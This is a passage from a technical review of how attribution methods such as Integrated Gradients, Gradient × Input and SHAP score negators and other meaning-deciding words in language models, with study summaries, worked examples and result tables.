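To test this, they restricted attention at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. From a chosen layer onwards, that position could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning. These two tokens normally receive 64% to 80% of the last position's attention, so the restriction removes only 20% to 36% of it. The restriction raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

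This is good evidence that later attention works against negation. But Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Accuracy also reached only 64% to 69%, so the models still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly.

The shortcut seems to arise early in training. Across OLMo-2 training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then rose and levelled off, whereas guessing would have kept it near 50%.

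### How "not" reaches the answer

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1 and Mistral correctly process negation, as in "X that is not Y", where Y is the negated word or phrase.

1. Early layers copy information about "not" to Y's position. By layer 4, a simple classifier that saw only the model's internal numbers at Y could tell almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated.
2. Middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama, carry information from there to the last position. Blocking attention in these layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.
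3. That information includes a meaning for "not Y". When Zhou and colleagues translated the attention outputs into vocabulary words, "not a gas" gave "solid", and "not located near the ocean" gave "inland".
4. The same layers also push down words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y is "Europe".
5. Later layers turn the new meaning into candidate answers. After "solid", for example, one internal feature promoted "metal" and "silver".

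Zhou and colleagues call the third step construction and the fourth suppression, and they think construction plays the larger part. They used a second language model as a judge. By its judgments, words related to "not Y" were among the most promoted in more than 80% of prompts, and words related to Y were among the most suppressed in more than 30%. But the judge could search the top ten words from each of nine layers, so some matches may be coincidences. The evidence for the fifth step comes from about 20 prompts that they inspected by hand, eight of which had interpretable features.

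Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In their account, "not" weakens the attention heads that look up the original answer, while other components promote a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". The two studies may disagree because they used different questions. A model can build a natural opposite for "not a gas", but "not the capital of Spain" has none.

Both studies found that "not" acts mainly through other words. Yoon and colleagues swapped parts of the attention between matched prompts and found that the direct path from the negator to the last position had an effect of only 1.3%. Most of the negator's influence went first to words such as "the capital of", which specify the type of answer. The negation circuit in the bilinear model described earlier also combined "not" with other information before affecting the next word.

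A causal study of an older model is harder to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, used 12,000 matched sentence pairs to study GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. For a target word $t$, their Negation Effect Score is

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

A positive score counts as a failure, so failure rates range from 25% for sentences about driving vehicles to 100% for sentences about capitals. This seems backwards. The paired sentences differ only in the negator, so the target is presumably the same word in both, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of" and after "Paris is not the capital of". A model that handles "not" correctly should make "France" less likely in the second sentence, which would make the score positive. The average score of 2.04 for capitals means negation made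 the target about eight times less likely, which looks more like sensitivity to negation than failure.

Al Mofael and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off in negated sentences raised the score, so the heads had been supporting the target word there. The researchers suggest that the heads may generally favor affirmative statements, which would make them similar to the shortcut heads in the larger models.

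Inserting the heads' activations from the affirmative sentence raised the score even further. If those activations carried the difference between the two sentences, the score should have moved towards zero. On 360 natural sentence pairs, switching the heads off lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. The study shows that a few heads influence how GPT-2 continues the negated test sentences, but it doesn't show whether or how the model reverses meaning.

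### Consequences for a negator's score

None of these studies scored the input words, so any conclusions about attribution are inferences. A low score for "not" may be correct when a shortcut produced the answer. If a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog" because later heads connect "amphibian" to "frog", a faithful explanation of that answer should score "amphibian" above "not". Since models repeat an answer more often when they are confident in it, low scores for "not" are probably most often correct for confident wrong answers.

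This defense of a low score is weaker when the target is the gap between "dog" and "frog". A sensitivity of 95% or more means that "not" nearly always changes that gap, so a score of zero for "not" would usually be wrong, even when the model answers "frog".

Which logit shows the effect of "not" also depends on how the model processes negation. If "not" mainly builds up "dog", as the construction account implies, its effect may barely show in the logit of "frog". If it mainly suppresses the original answer, attributing the logit of "frog" should give "not" a clear negative score. Someone who looks at only one logit could conclude that "not" had no effect when it acted on the other.

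A third consequence affects methods that score positions in a middle layer instead of the input embeddings. In Llama, the position of "amphibian" contains information about "not" from the early layers on. Multiplying the gradient at layer 10 by the activations there could therefore credit "amphibian" with the negation and leave "not" with little. By layer 20, much of that credit may go to the last position. The scores would describe the layer correctly, but a heat map that shows them over the original words would be misleading.

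Methods that rely on attention from the last position have a similar problem, because the negator has little direct effect on that position. Gradient × Input and IG avoid it if they start from the input embeddings, since backpropagation traces the effect of "not" through the other positions back to the word itself. Whether IG's path distorts the result in large language models is disputed, as covered earlier. Scoring the same prompt at the embeddings and at a middle layer can reveal the problem. If "not" gets less credit at the middle layer and the word after it gets more, the choice of layer is probably responsible.

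### Explaining one answer or the choice between two

To predict the next word, a language model has to get its part of speech, number and topic right, among other things. An explanation of one word's logit mixes the evidence for all of these. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with GPT-2 and the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continues with "barking". Standard methods tend to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which is followed by a verb ending in "-ing".

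Their remedy is to explain why the model predicted a target word $y_t$ instead of another word $y_f$, which they call the foil. The slope then comes from the difference between the two outputs:

$$g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\left[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. The contrastive plain gradient is the L1 norm of $g^*_i$, and contrastive Gradient × Input is $g^*_i \cdot x_i$. The word "dog" supports "barking" when the foil is "crying", while "stop" supports "barking" when the foil is "walking", because people more often want to stop barking than walking. "Stop" acts somewhat like an implicit negator here, and its importance appears only with a suitable foil.

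The amphibian prompt shows how much this can matter for "not". The logits given earlier were 5 for "frog" and 4 for "dog". If both are 0 at the baseline, "not" and "amphibian" combine as a simple product, and the words left out of the table have no effect, then "not" lowers "frog" by 1 and raises "dog" by 2. IG attributes half of each change to "not" because it splits the product's effect equally between the two words.

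| Word | IG for "frog" | IG for "dog" | IG for "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| not | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| amphibian | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| a | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

For the model's answer, "frog", "not" has the smallest of the four scores, smaller even than "a", which only signals that a noun comes next. For the choice between "dog" and "frog", "a" no longer contributes and "not" has the second-largest score. Its score of 1.5 is positive, so the negation pushed in the right direction, but the scores sum to −1, so it wasn't enough. Zhou and colleagues found this same pattern of sensitivity without accuracy.

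Even the contrastive score is only half the effect of the minimal pair, since replacing "indeed" with "not" raises the gap by 3.

The right-hand column is the "dog" column minus the "frog" column. This shortcut works for IG, Gradient × Input, occlusion and Shapley values, but not for the plain gradient. Suppose the slopes for "not" are (0.3, −0.4) for "frog" and (−0.3, 0.4) for "dog". They point in opposite directions, but both have an L1 norm of 0.7, so subtracting the norms gives 0. Subtracting the slopes first and then taking the norm gives 1.4.

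A badly chosen foil can also hide a negator's effect. "Cat" is as good an answer as "dog" to the amphibian prompt, so "not" probably raises both about equally. The score of "not" for "dog" instead of "cat" would then correctly be near zero. A test of whether a model used a negator should use the answer that would be right without it as the foil.

To find the components that process negation, Zhou and colleagues measure how much each component favors "dog" over "frog" in the negated prompt, then subtract the same quantity for the affirmative prompt. In the example, the result for the whole model is −1 − (−4) = 3, the full effect of replacing "indeed" with "not". They score components rather than words, but the same subtraction could help with words because it removes anything that favors "dog" in both prompts.

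Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on 12 grammatical patterns where they could specify the deciding word in advance. For example, in "Katherine can't help herself", "Katherine" determines that the last word should be "herself" rather than "himself". Across GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the deciding words better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model would output.

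The test assumes that the models use the same evidence as a grammarian, so it partly measures plausibility. None of the 12 patterns has a negator as the deciding word. The case for using contrastive targets with negation therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above, which is fairly strong. Later work has adopted contrastive targets, including *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which compares several contrastive methods.

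### "Very little positive"

The most direct published example of a gradient method handling a meaning-reversing phrase in a large language model comes from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, a paper they later revised and retitled *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions*. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. At each layer, position $i$ gets the score

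$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is the information in channel $c$ available from position $i$ to the last position, and $w_c$ is the slope of the next word's logit with respect to that channel. The factor $\lambda_i$ is the "loosened" attention that position $i$ receives, which Huang and Chan rescale so that positions with little attention still count. The ReLU removes contributions that work against the predicted word. The method adds up the scores from several layers, 32 by default.

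The Grad-ELLM paper applies its method to a film review that begins "There really is very little positive that can be said about this film". The model correctly classified the review as negative. Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive", raw attention highlighted only "positive", and the plain gradient highlighted none of the phrase. The first version of the paper doesn't show the integrated gradients scores for this review.

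A reader would prefer Grad-ELLM's explanation, but Huang and Chan chose the example, and the explanation may not be faithful. The review goes on to call the hero "truly unconvincing", the plot silly and the film "wholly dull", so the model probably didn't need the opening phrase to classify the review. Huang and Chan's own measurement gives another reason for doubt. Randomly removing about a tenth of the tokens, mostly those that Grad-ELLM scored highly, changed the model's output only 4% as much as blanking the whole review.

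A fairer test would use only the opening sentence and replace "very little" with "a lot that is". Grad-ELLM scores positions within layers, so its score for "positive" may include part of the effect of "little". Highlighting all three words makes this harder to notice.

Huang and Chan made a broader comparison, using Llama and Mistral models on five datasets, two of them film reviews. They randomly kept or removed tokens, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and measured how the models' next-word probabilities changed. They adjusted the sampling probabilities so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens. The table gives averages from the first version of the paper; higher scores are better.

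| Method | Llama: keep | Llama: remove | Mistral: keep | Mistral: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Raw attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |

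IG did worse than random scores in every column, but a simpler test on the film reviews suggests that its scores were not useless. When Huang and Chan added words back in order of their IG scores, the models recovered the original label much sooner than with a random order. The error measure was 0.143 against 0.197 for Llama, and 0.140 against 0.195 for Mistral. When they deleted words in order of score, IG did about as well as a random order.

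The random scores probably did so well in the first comparison partly because of how the test converts scores into probabilities. In the paper's revised version, random scores perform poorly, and no method is consistently best on the "keep" measure. IG also used only 16 steps there, fewer than it usually needs. IG's low rank is weak evidence that it neglects "not", because none of these averages separates negators from other words.

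### Negative prefixes in two tasks

*Revisiting subword tokenization*, which looked at words such as "unhappy" and "effortless", is the only study here that applies IG to negation in a large language model. IG gave the negative affixes high scores when the task was to judge a word's sentiment, but the scores showed no clear pattern when the task was to say whether a word contained a negation. Both tasks used Flan-T5-xxl, which has 11 billion parameters, and the target was the probability of the model's answer.

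In the second task, the model recognized about 86% of the words with negative affixes and at least 97% of the others, so failure at the task does not explain the missing pattern. The model must have used some information about the words, but IG did not consistently trace that information to the affixes.

One possible reason is that the model has memorized many of these words whole. The study tested this with invented words such as "dis-roagly", which a model can't have memorized. Flan-T5 recognized the negation in only 63% of them, even though a hyphen set off the prefix. The study attributes most of these errors to affixes whose meaning depends on the word they attach to. The model also correctly rejected 96% of 330 words that only appear to begin or end with a negative affix. So it doesn't treat every "un" or "de" as a negation, and a faithful method should divide credit between the affix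 and the rest of the word.

In the sentiment task, by contrast, the affix may by itself signal criticism. Across three language models, accuracy on review sentences fell slightly when the researchers replaced words such as "uninteresting" with "not interesting". They conclude that an affix is a stronger sentiment cue than a separate "not". A high score for "un-" in one task and an unclear score in the other could therefore both be faithful.

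The study shows only selected heat maps and gives no average scores, so it can't rule out that IG missed the affixes in the detection task. Tokenization makes a larger study difficult, because even Flan-T5's tokenizer, the best of those tested, kept the affix as a separate token in only about 75% of the words. A useful next step would be to score how much the affix in those 75% pushes the model towards "negation" instead of "no negation", and compare the results with scores for a prefix that doesn't negate, such as "re-" in "rewrite".

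## Whether scores follow other words that decide meaning

Short words other than negators can also decide an answer. Changing "how many" to "what color" turns a question about number into one about color, and removing "remaining" from "25% of the remaining students" changes the quantity. Researchers have tested attribution scores on such words more often than on negators, and in some of the tests they inserted the decisive word themselves.

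### Question words that a model ignores

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied IG to three question-answering networks. The first answers questions about images. Their baseline for it was an empty question with the image left in place, so the scores measure only what the question added.

Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very". IG gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It gave the other words, including "symmetrical", low scores because the network barely used them. When Mudrakarta and colleagues changed the low-scored words, the network still answered "very", even to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

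Across many questions, the highest scores mostly went to words such as "there", "what" and "how", while nouns often got very low scores. If the scores are right, replacing a noun should rarely change the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues took questions that the network had answered correctly and replaced the subject with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet". The network gave the same answer in 75.6% of cases.

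If the scores are right, adding irrelevant words can also cause wrong answers when the network relies on those words. To test this, the researchers added empty phrases to the questions. They built attack phrases, such as "in not many words", from high-scored words and control phrases, such as "tell me", from low-scored ones. They repeated the test on a second network, Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "take the first row".

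| Correct answers | Image questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| With every control phrase | 46.9% | 27.1% |
| With every attack phrase | 19% | 3.3% |

The negator in this experiment should have had no effect, because adding "in not a lot of words" to the end of a question doesn't change its meaning. But IG had identified "not" as a trigger for three of Neural Programmer's operations, including the one that picks the smallest value, and adding the phrase to the questions cut accuracy from 33.5% to 10.0%. IG seems to have detected that the network reacts to "not" even where the word is irrelevant. The phrase also contains "of", another trigger, so a comparison with "in a lot of words" would have better isolated the effect of "not".

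### What the intervention adds to a heat map

A heat map alone can't show whether the low score for "symmetrical" comes from the method or the model, but changing the word and rerunning the network can. Tests that add phrases also need controls, because any added phrase makes a question slightly odd. On image questions, the control phrases alone lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so only the further 28-point drop supports the attribution scores.

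The match between scores and interventions is imperfect evidence for IG. The attack phrases were mostly longer than the controls. The image network also kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when it got no question at all, so many answers would have stayed correct after any change to the subject. The paper's most striking result is that the network kept more than half its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color", but the 44.3% figure shows that most of that accuracy didn't need the word.

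These tests rely mainly on words that scored high or low across many questions. The third network, which finds answers in a passage of text, provides evidence about individual questions. Earlier researchers had fooled such networks by adding a misleading sentence to the passage, and Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these attacks. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that IG had scored highly in the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. IG scores therefore helped predict whether an attack on a particular question would fail, though far from perfectly.

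The paper tests no other attribution method, so occlusion might have led to the same predictions. The equivalent experiment for negators would be to sort sentences by the score of "not", predict that deleting a low-scored "not" will barely change the output, and then test this by deleting it.

### Words planted as shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues, who found large differences between variants of the same method, got those results by training models on shortcuts that they had created. They invented new tokens, inserted them into real texts and let the tokens determine the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

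- **Single token.** One token gives the label by itself.
- **Token in context.** The token gives the label only if a second special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two tokens appear in every example, and the one that comes first gives the label.

A model trained on this data labeled new examples that contained planted tokens almost perfectly, while a model trained on the original data did no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have decided the answers, and a faithful method should rank them first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top (the top one for single tokens, the top two for the others), averaged over three datasets. Integrated gradients (IG) was applied to the logit.

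| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, IG with zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, IG with mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LSTM, plain gradient (L2 norm) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
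| LSTM, IG with zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but the worst of these methods on the LSTM, so no method was best overall. Methods that found single tokens also didn't always find pairs. On long film reviews, Gradient × Input found all the single tokens in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context. These results come from one training run per model.

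On BERT, IG with a zero baseline got exactly the same results as Gradient × Input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's design may explain this. Its first operation on the embeddings is to rescale them to a standard size. If the whole embedding shrinks towards zero, including the part that encodes position, this operation undoes the shrinking. For any strength $\alpha$ above zero,

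$$f(\alpha x) = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The slopes along the path are then multiples of the slopes at the real input. With $m$ equally spaced steps,

$$\text{IG}_i = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right) \times \text{Gradient} \times \text{Input}_i$$

Integrated Gradients (IG) loses its main advantage in a model whose output stays the same when a sentence's embeddings are halved. With 100 steps, every IG score is about 5.2 times the Gradient × Input score, so both methods rank the words identically. If the slope for "not" is zero at the real input, IG also gives "not" a score of zero.

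The two-token shortcuts are the closest to negation, because neither token decides the label alone. But in the context shortcut, the second token only makes the first one count towards the label, whereas "not" reverses the meaning of the word it applies to. A closer test would insert a token that reverses the label another token indicates.

Ranking by signed score can also put a word the model used at the bottom of the list. When a model correctly labels "not good" as negative, for example, "good" may count against that label and so rank low. The same could happen to one token of an ordered pair, so the table may understate how well IG and Gradient × Input detect pairs. Signed ranking can't explain their failures on single tokens in BERT.

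### When the deciding example is not needed

Ye and colleagues placed one deciding example among ambiguous ones in a prompt. They found that IG did worst of the gradient methods on all six of their tasks, though it was at a disadvantage because it used a different target. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but they did not do much worse as prompts grew from 10 examples to 100.

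Even erasing examples one at a time often failed to pick out the deciding one. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the deciding example and checked how often Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, still answered correctly.

| The two possible rules | Correct without the example, first rule | Correct without the example, second rule | Erasure ranks the example in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
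| Add tokens or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% |
| Choose by position or choose the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% |
| Look at the verb or the object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Look at the tense or the article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| Look for an adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% |

On the verb-or-object task, the model always defaulted to the verb rule. In the half of the questions where that rule was correct, the deciding example changed nothing, so a faithful method need not rank it highly. A method that ranked perfectly in the other half and at chance in this one would score about 60%, close to erasure's 56.1%. This explanation fits the last task less well, because the model's default was weaker there but erasure still did poorly.

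The test's answer key is therefore partly wrong, because it records which example a reasoner with no prior preference would need, and the model did have preferences. A method that ranked that example first every time would score 100% but misdescribe the model in some cases. Any test that assumes "not" must score highly carries the same risk, since the rest of a review may be enough to make its verdict clear.

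### Irrelevant words in long prompts

Large language models often receive thousands of words, of which only a few matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods on such inputs in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They then measured what share of the total score went to the parts they counted as relevant, which were the system prompt (the opening instructions), the sentence with the password and the final question. The seven methods included the plain gradient and Gradient × Input but not IG.

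On Llama-2-7B, all seven methods gave most of their score to irrelevant text, and the irrelevant share grew with the length of the prompt. Some of that growth occurs simply because longer prompts contain more irrelevant text. If every token got the same score, the relevant share would still fall from 7.5% to 1.9% as the prompt grew from 1,000 tokens to 4,000. The last two columns of the table correct for this by dividing the average score of a relevant token by that of an irrelevant one.

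| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 4,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain gradient | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AT2 (learned from attention) | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |

TokenSHAP and AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens about as well in long prompts as in short ones. The two gradient methods got worse as prompts grew longer, and by 4,000 tokens Gradient × Input was no better than giving every token the same score. Gradient methods may therefore be unreliable for checking whether a model used the "not" in one line of a long set of instructions.

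The test is also weak because Zhang and colleagues assume that the unrelated text has no influence on the output but don't measure it. A slight change to that text could slightly lower the model's probability for the password, and a plain gradient would correctly reflect that. Many of the "relevant" tokens, such as those in "You are a helpful AI chat bot", probably matter little.

In an example scored with AT2, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and frequent function words such as "the", "is" and "of". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) found a similar pattern in IG. The study fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to detect statements about causes, which usually contain a marker such as "because" or "cause". The model was almost always right. The tokens IG scored highest included causal verbs such as "made" and "changed", but also punctuation,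 determiners and topic words such as "climate".

Kamp and colleagues also trained models on random sequences of periods and commas with random labels, so no token should score higher than another. The plain gradient was strongly biased toward the beginning of the sequence. On ModernBERT, IG's top-scoring tokens were spread more evenly over positions but were more often periods than commas. Some of these biases may come from the models, since the output of a model that has learned nothing useful can still depend more on some tokens than on others. Either way, a high score for "not" is more convincing if "not" doesn't also score highly in a model trained on random labels.

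*DMDIntel* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports a different bias in hate speech detection, where IG concentrates on openly toxic words and overlooks words that matter only in context. "Not" would belong to the second group. But masking the words that IG selected sharply reduced the models' accuracy, so the models may really have relied on the toxic words.

In longer texts, it is also less certain which words a method should highlight, because many may contribute to the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that several established methods did well when one short span contained the answer, but all of them did much worse on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. A short sentence with a single negator is closer to the short-span case.

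Zhang and colleagues also give a clear example of a model missing a decisive word. In a math problem about 20 dance students, a fifth take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25% of all 20 and answered that 55% take hip-hop, instead of 60%. When the researchers increased the model's attention to "remaining", it answered correctly. They did this for 50 problems that the model had misread, choosing the overlooked words by hand, and corrected 45 of them.

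In these cases a low score for "remaining" would probably have been right, because the model hadn't used the word properly. The study doesn't report such scores, or the effect of increasing attention to another word. The same experiment would work for a model that overlooks "not".

### Whether the sign is reliable

The sign of a negator's score shows which way the negator pushed the output only if the method gets the sign right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, which include IG and SHAP, need not do so. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have alone. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no way of inferring from these scores whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the output is guaranteed in general to beat guessing.

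In the toy switch that flips at 0.9, IG gives "good" a score of +0.8 in "not good", even though strengthening "good" slightly would lower the output. The score is positive because of what happened earlier on the path. The theorem doesn't establish how often trained models behave this way, and for a negator it is usually more useful to compare outputs with and without the word. The paper's remedy is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which for "not" could be as simple as a minimal pair.

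Averaging signed scores over many texts can also hide the effect of a negator, because the sign of its score can depend on the word it negates. In the toy model, IG gives "not" −1 in "not good" and +1 in "not bad", for an average of zero. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that a model or a method neglects "not". *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found similar changes of sign in models that predict loan defaults. The score for income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases, even though income affected the output most. Part of the reason was legitimate, because the effect of income depended on the size of the loan.

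*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested size and sign separately, using features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words. A sparse autoencoder had split the model's activations into 32,768 features. The study trained two small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from these features and scored each feature's contribution to the prediction. It then strengthened 116 features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives the correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

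| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and Gradient × Input (identical here) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| With a hidden layer | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| With a hidden layer | IG | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| With a hidden layer | Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and IG predicted moderately well how much a feature mattered but not which way it pushed. Taken at face value, this would be discouraging for anyone who relies on the sign of a negator's score. But the way the study averaged its scores makes the result much less surprising. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is

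$$\text{score}_j = w_j \times \left(\text{average activation in test reviews} - \text{average activation in reference reviews}\right)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely a matter of chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.51, its score is −0.02, although the feature pushes the prediction up. The weights, which don't involve this subtraction, did predict direction.

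Scores for individual reviews avoid the averaging. Among features active in a review, the correlation between SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the other. These correlations are weak, perhaps partly because the scores explain the small classifiers while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the signs of attribution scores in general, but it doesn't measure how often IG gets the sign of "not" wrong.

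The study also edited reviews to see whether scores could identify the features that an edit had changed. When the edit inserted a sentiment clause into a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted a sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The study suggests that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. If negators behave similarly, scores should reveal more about "not" in "The film is not good" than about its absence in "The film is good".
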